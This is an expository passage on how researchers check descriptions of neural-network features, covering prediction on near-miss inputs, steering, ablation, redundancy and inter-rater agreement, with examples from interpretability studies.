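The simplest check on a description is whether it predicts a feature's activity on inputs not used to write it. Tigges and colleagues report that their descriptions predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison passages were random. The description "American places" might do well on that test even for a neuron that specifically detects Colorado. A stricter test would use near misses, such as passages about Utah for the Colorado neuron, or about coffins and tea for the coffee feature.

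Cammarata's interpretation of the neuron that responds to animal faces and car fronts leads to predictions of this kind. IBTimes UK reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes lower its activity. One would not have predicted either result from the label "cats and cars".

Researchers should also check what happens when they change the feature. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, raising a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum activity changed a model's directions to a nearby shop from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". Ronge and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 in similar ways, but the effects depended heavily on the layer, the context and the size of the change. They also had difficulty distinguishing features with similar themes. One striking example of steering is therefore weak evidence that a feature's label is correct.

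Tigges and colleagues tested a neuron's description by switching the neuron off and then replacing its activity with values predicted from the description. In the neuron's most active range, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage, so the description captured most of the neuron's effect on the model.

A description of a feature may be right even if removing the feature has no effect, because other parts of the network may do the same job. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Researchers may need to remove a group of features before they see any effect.

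Measuring agreement between raters is a check on the human side of the method. The two CoinRun raters who disagreed so widely about the same network were evidently applying different standards. High agreement can also be misleading, because two raters who each call 90% of neurons interpretable at random will agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. A more informative test would be to have people describe the same neuron independently and see whether their descriptions predict the same activity on new inputs.

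A feature that fails all these checks may still be interpretable with a better method. The case that a feature is real but uninterpretable would be stronger if removing it made the network worse at its task on new data, and if researchers had tried neurons, autoencoders and output contributions and failed to describe it with any of them. The 2% to 4% of neuron poles that Cammarata could not explain would be good candidates to test.
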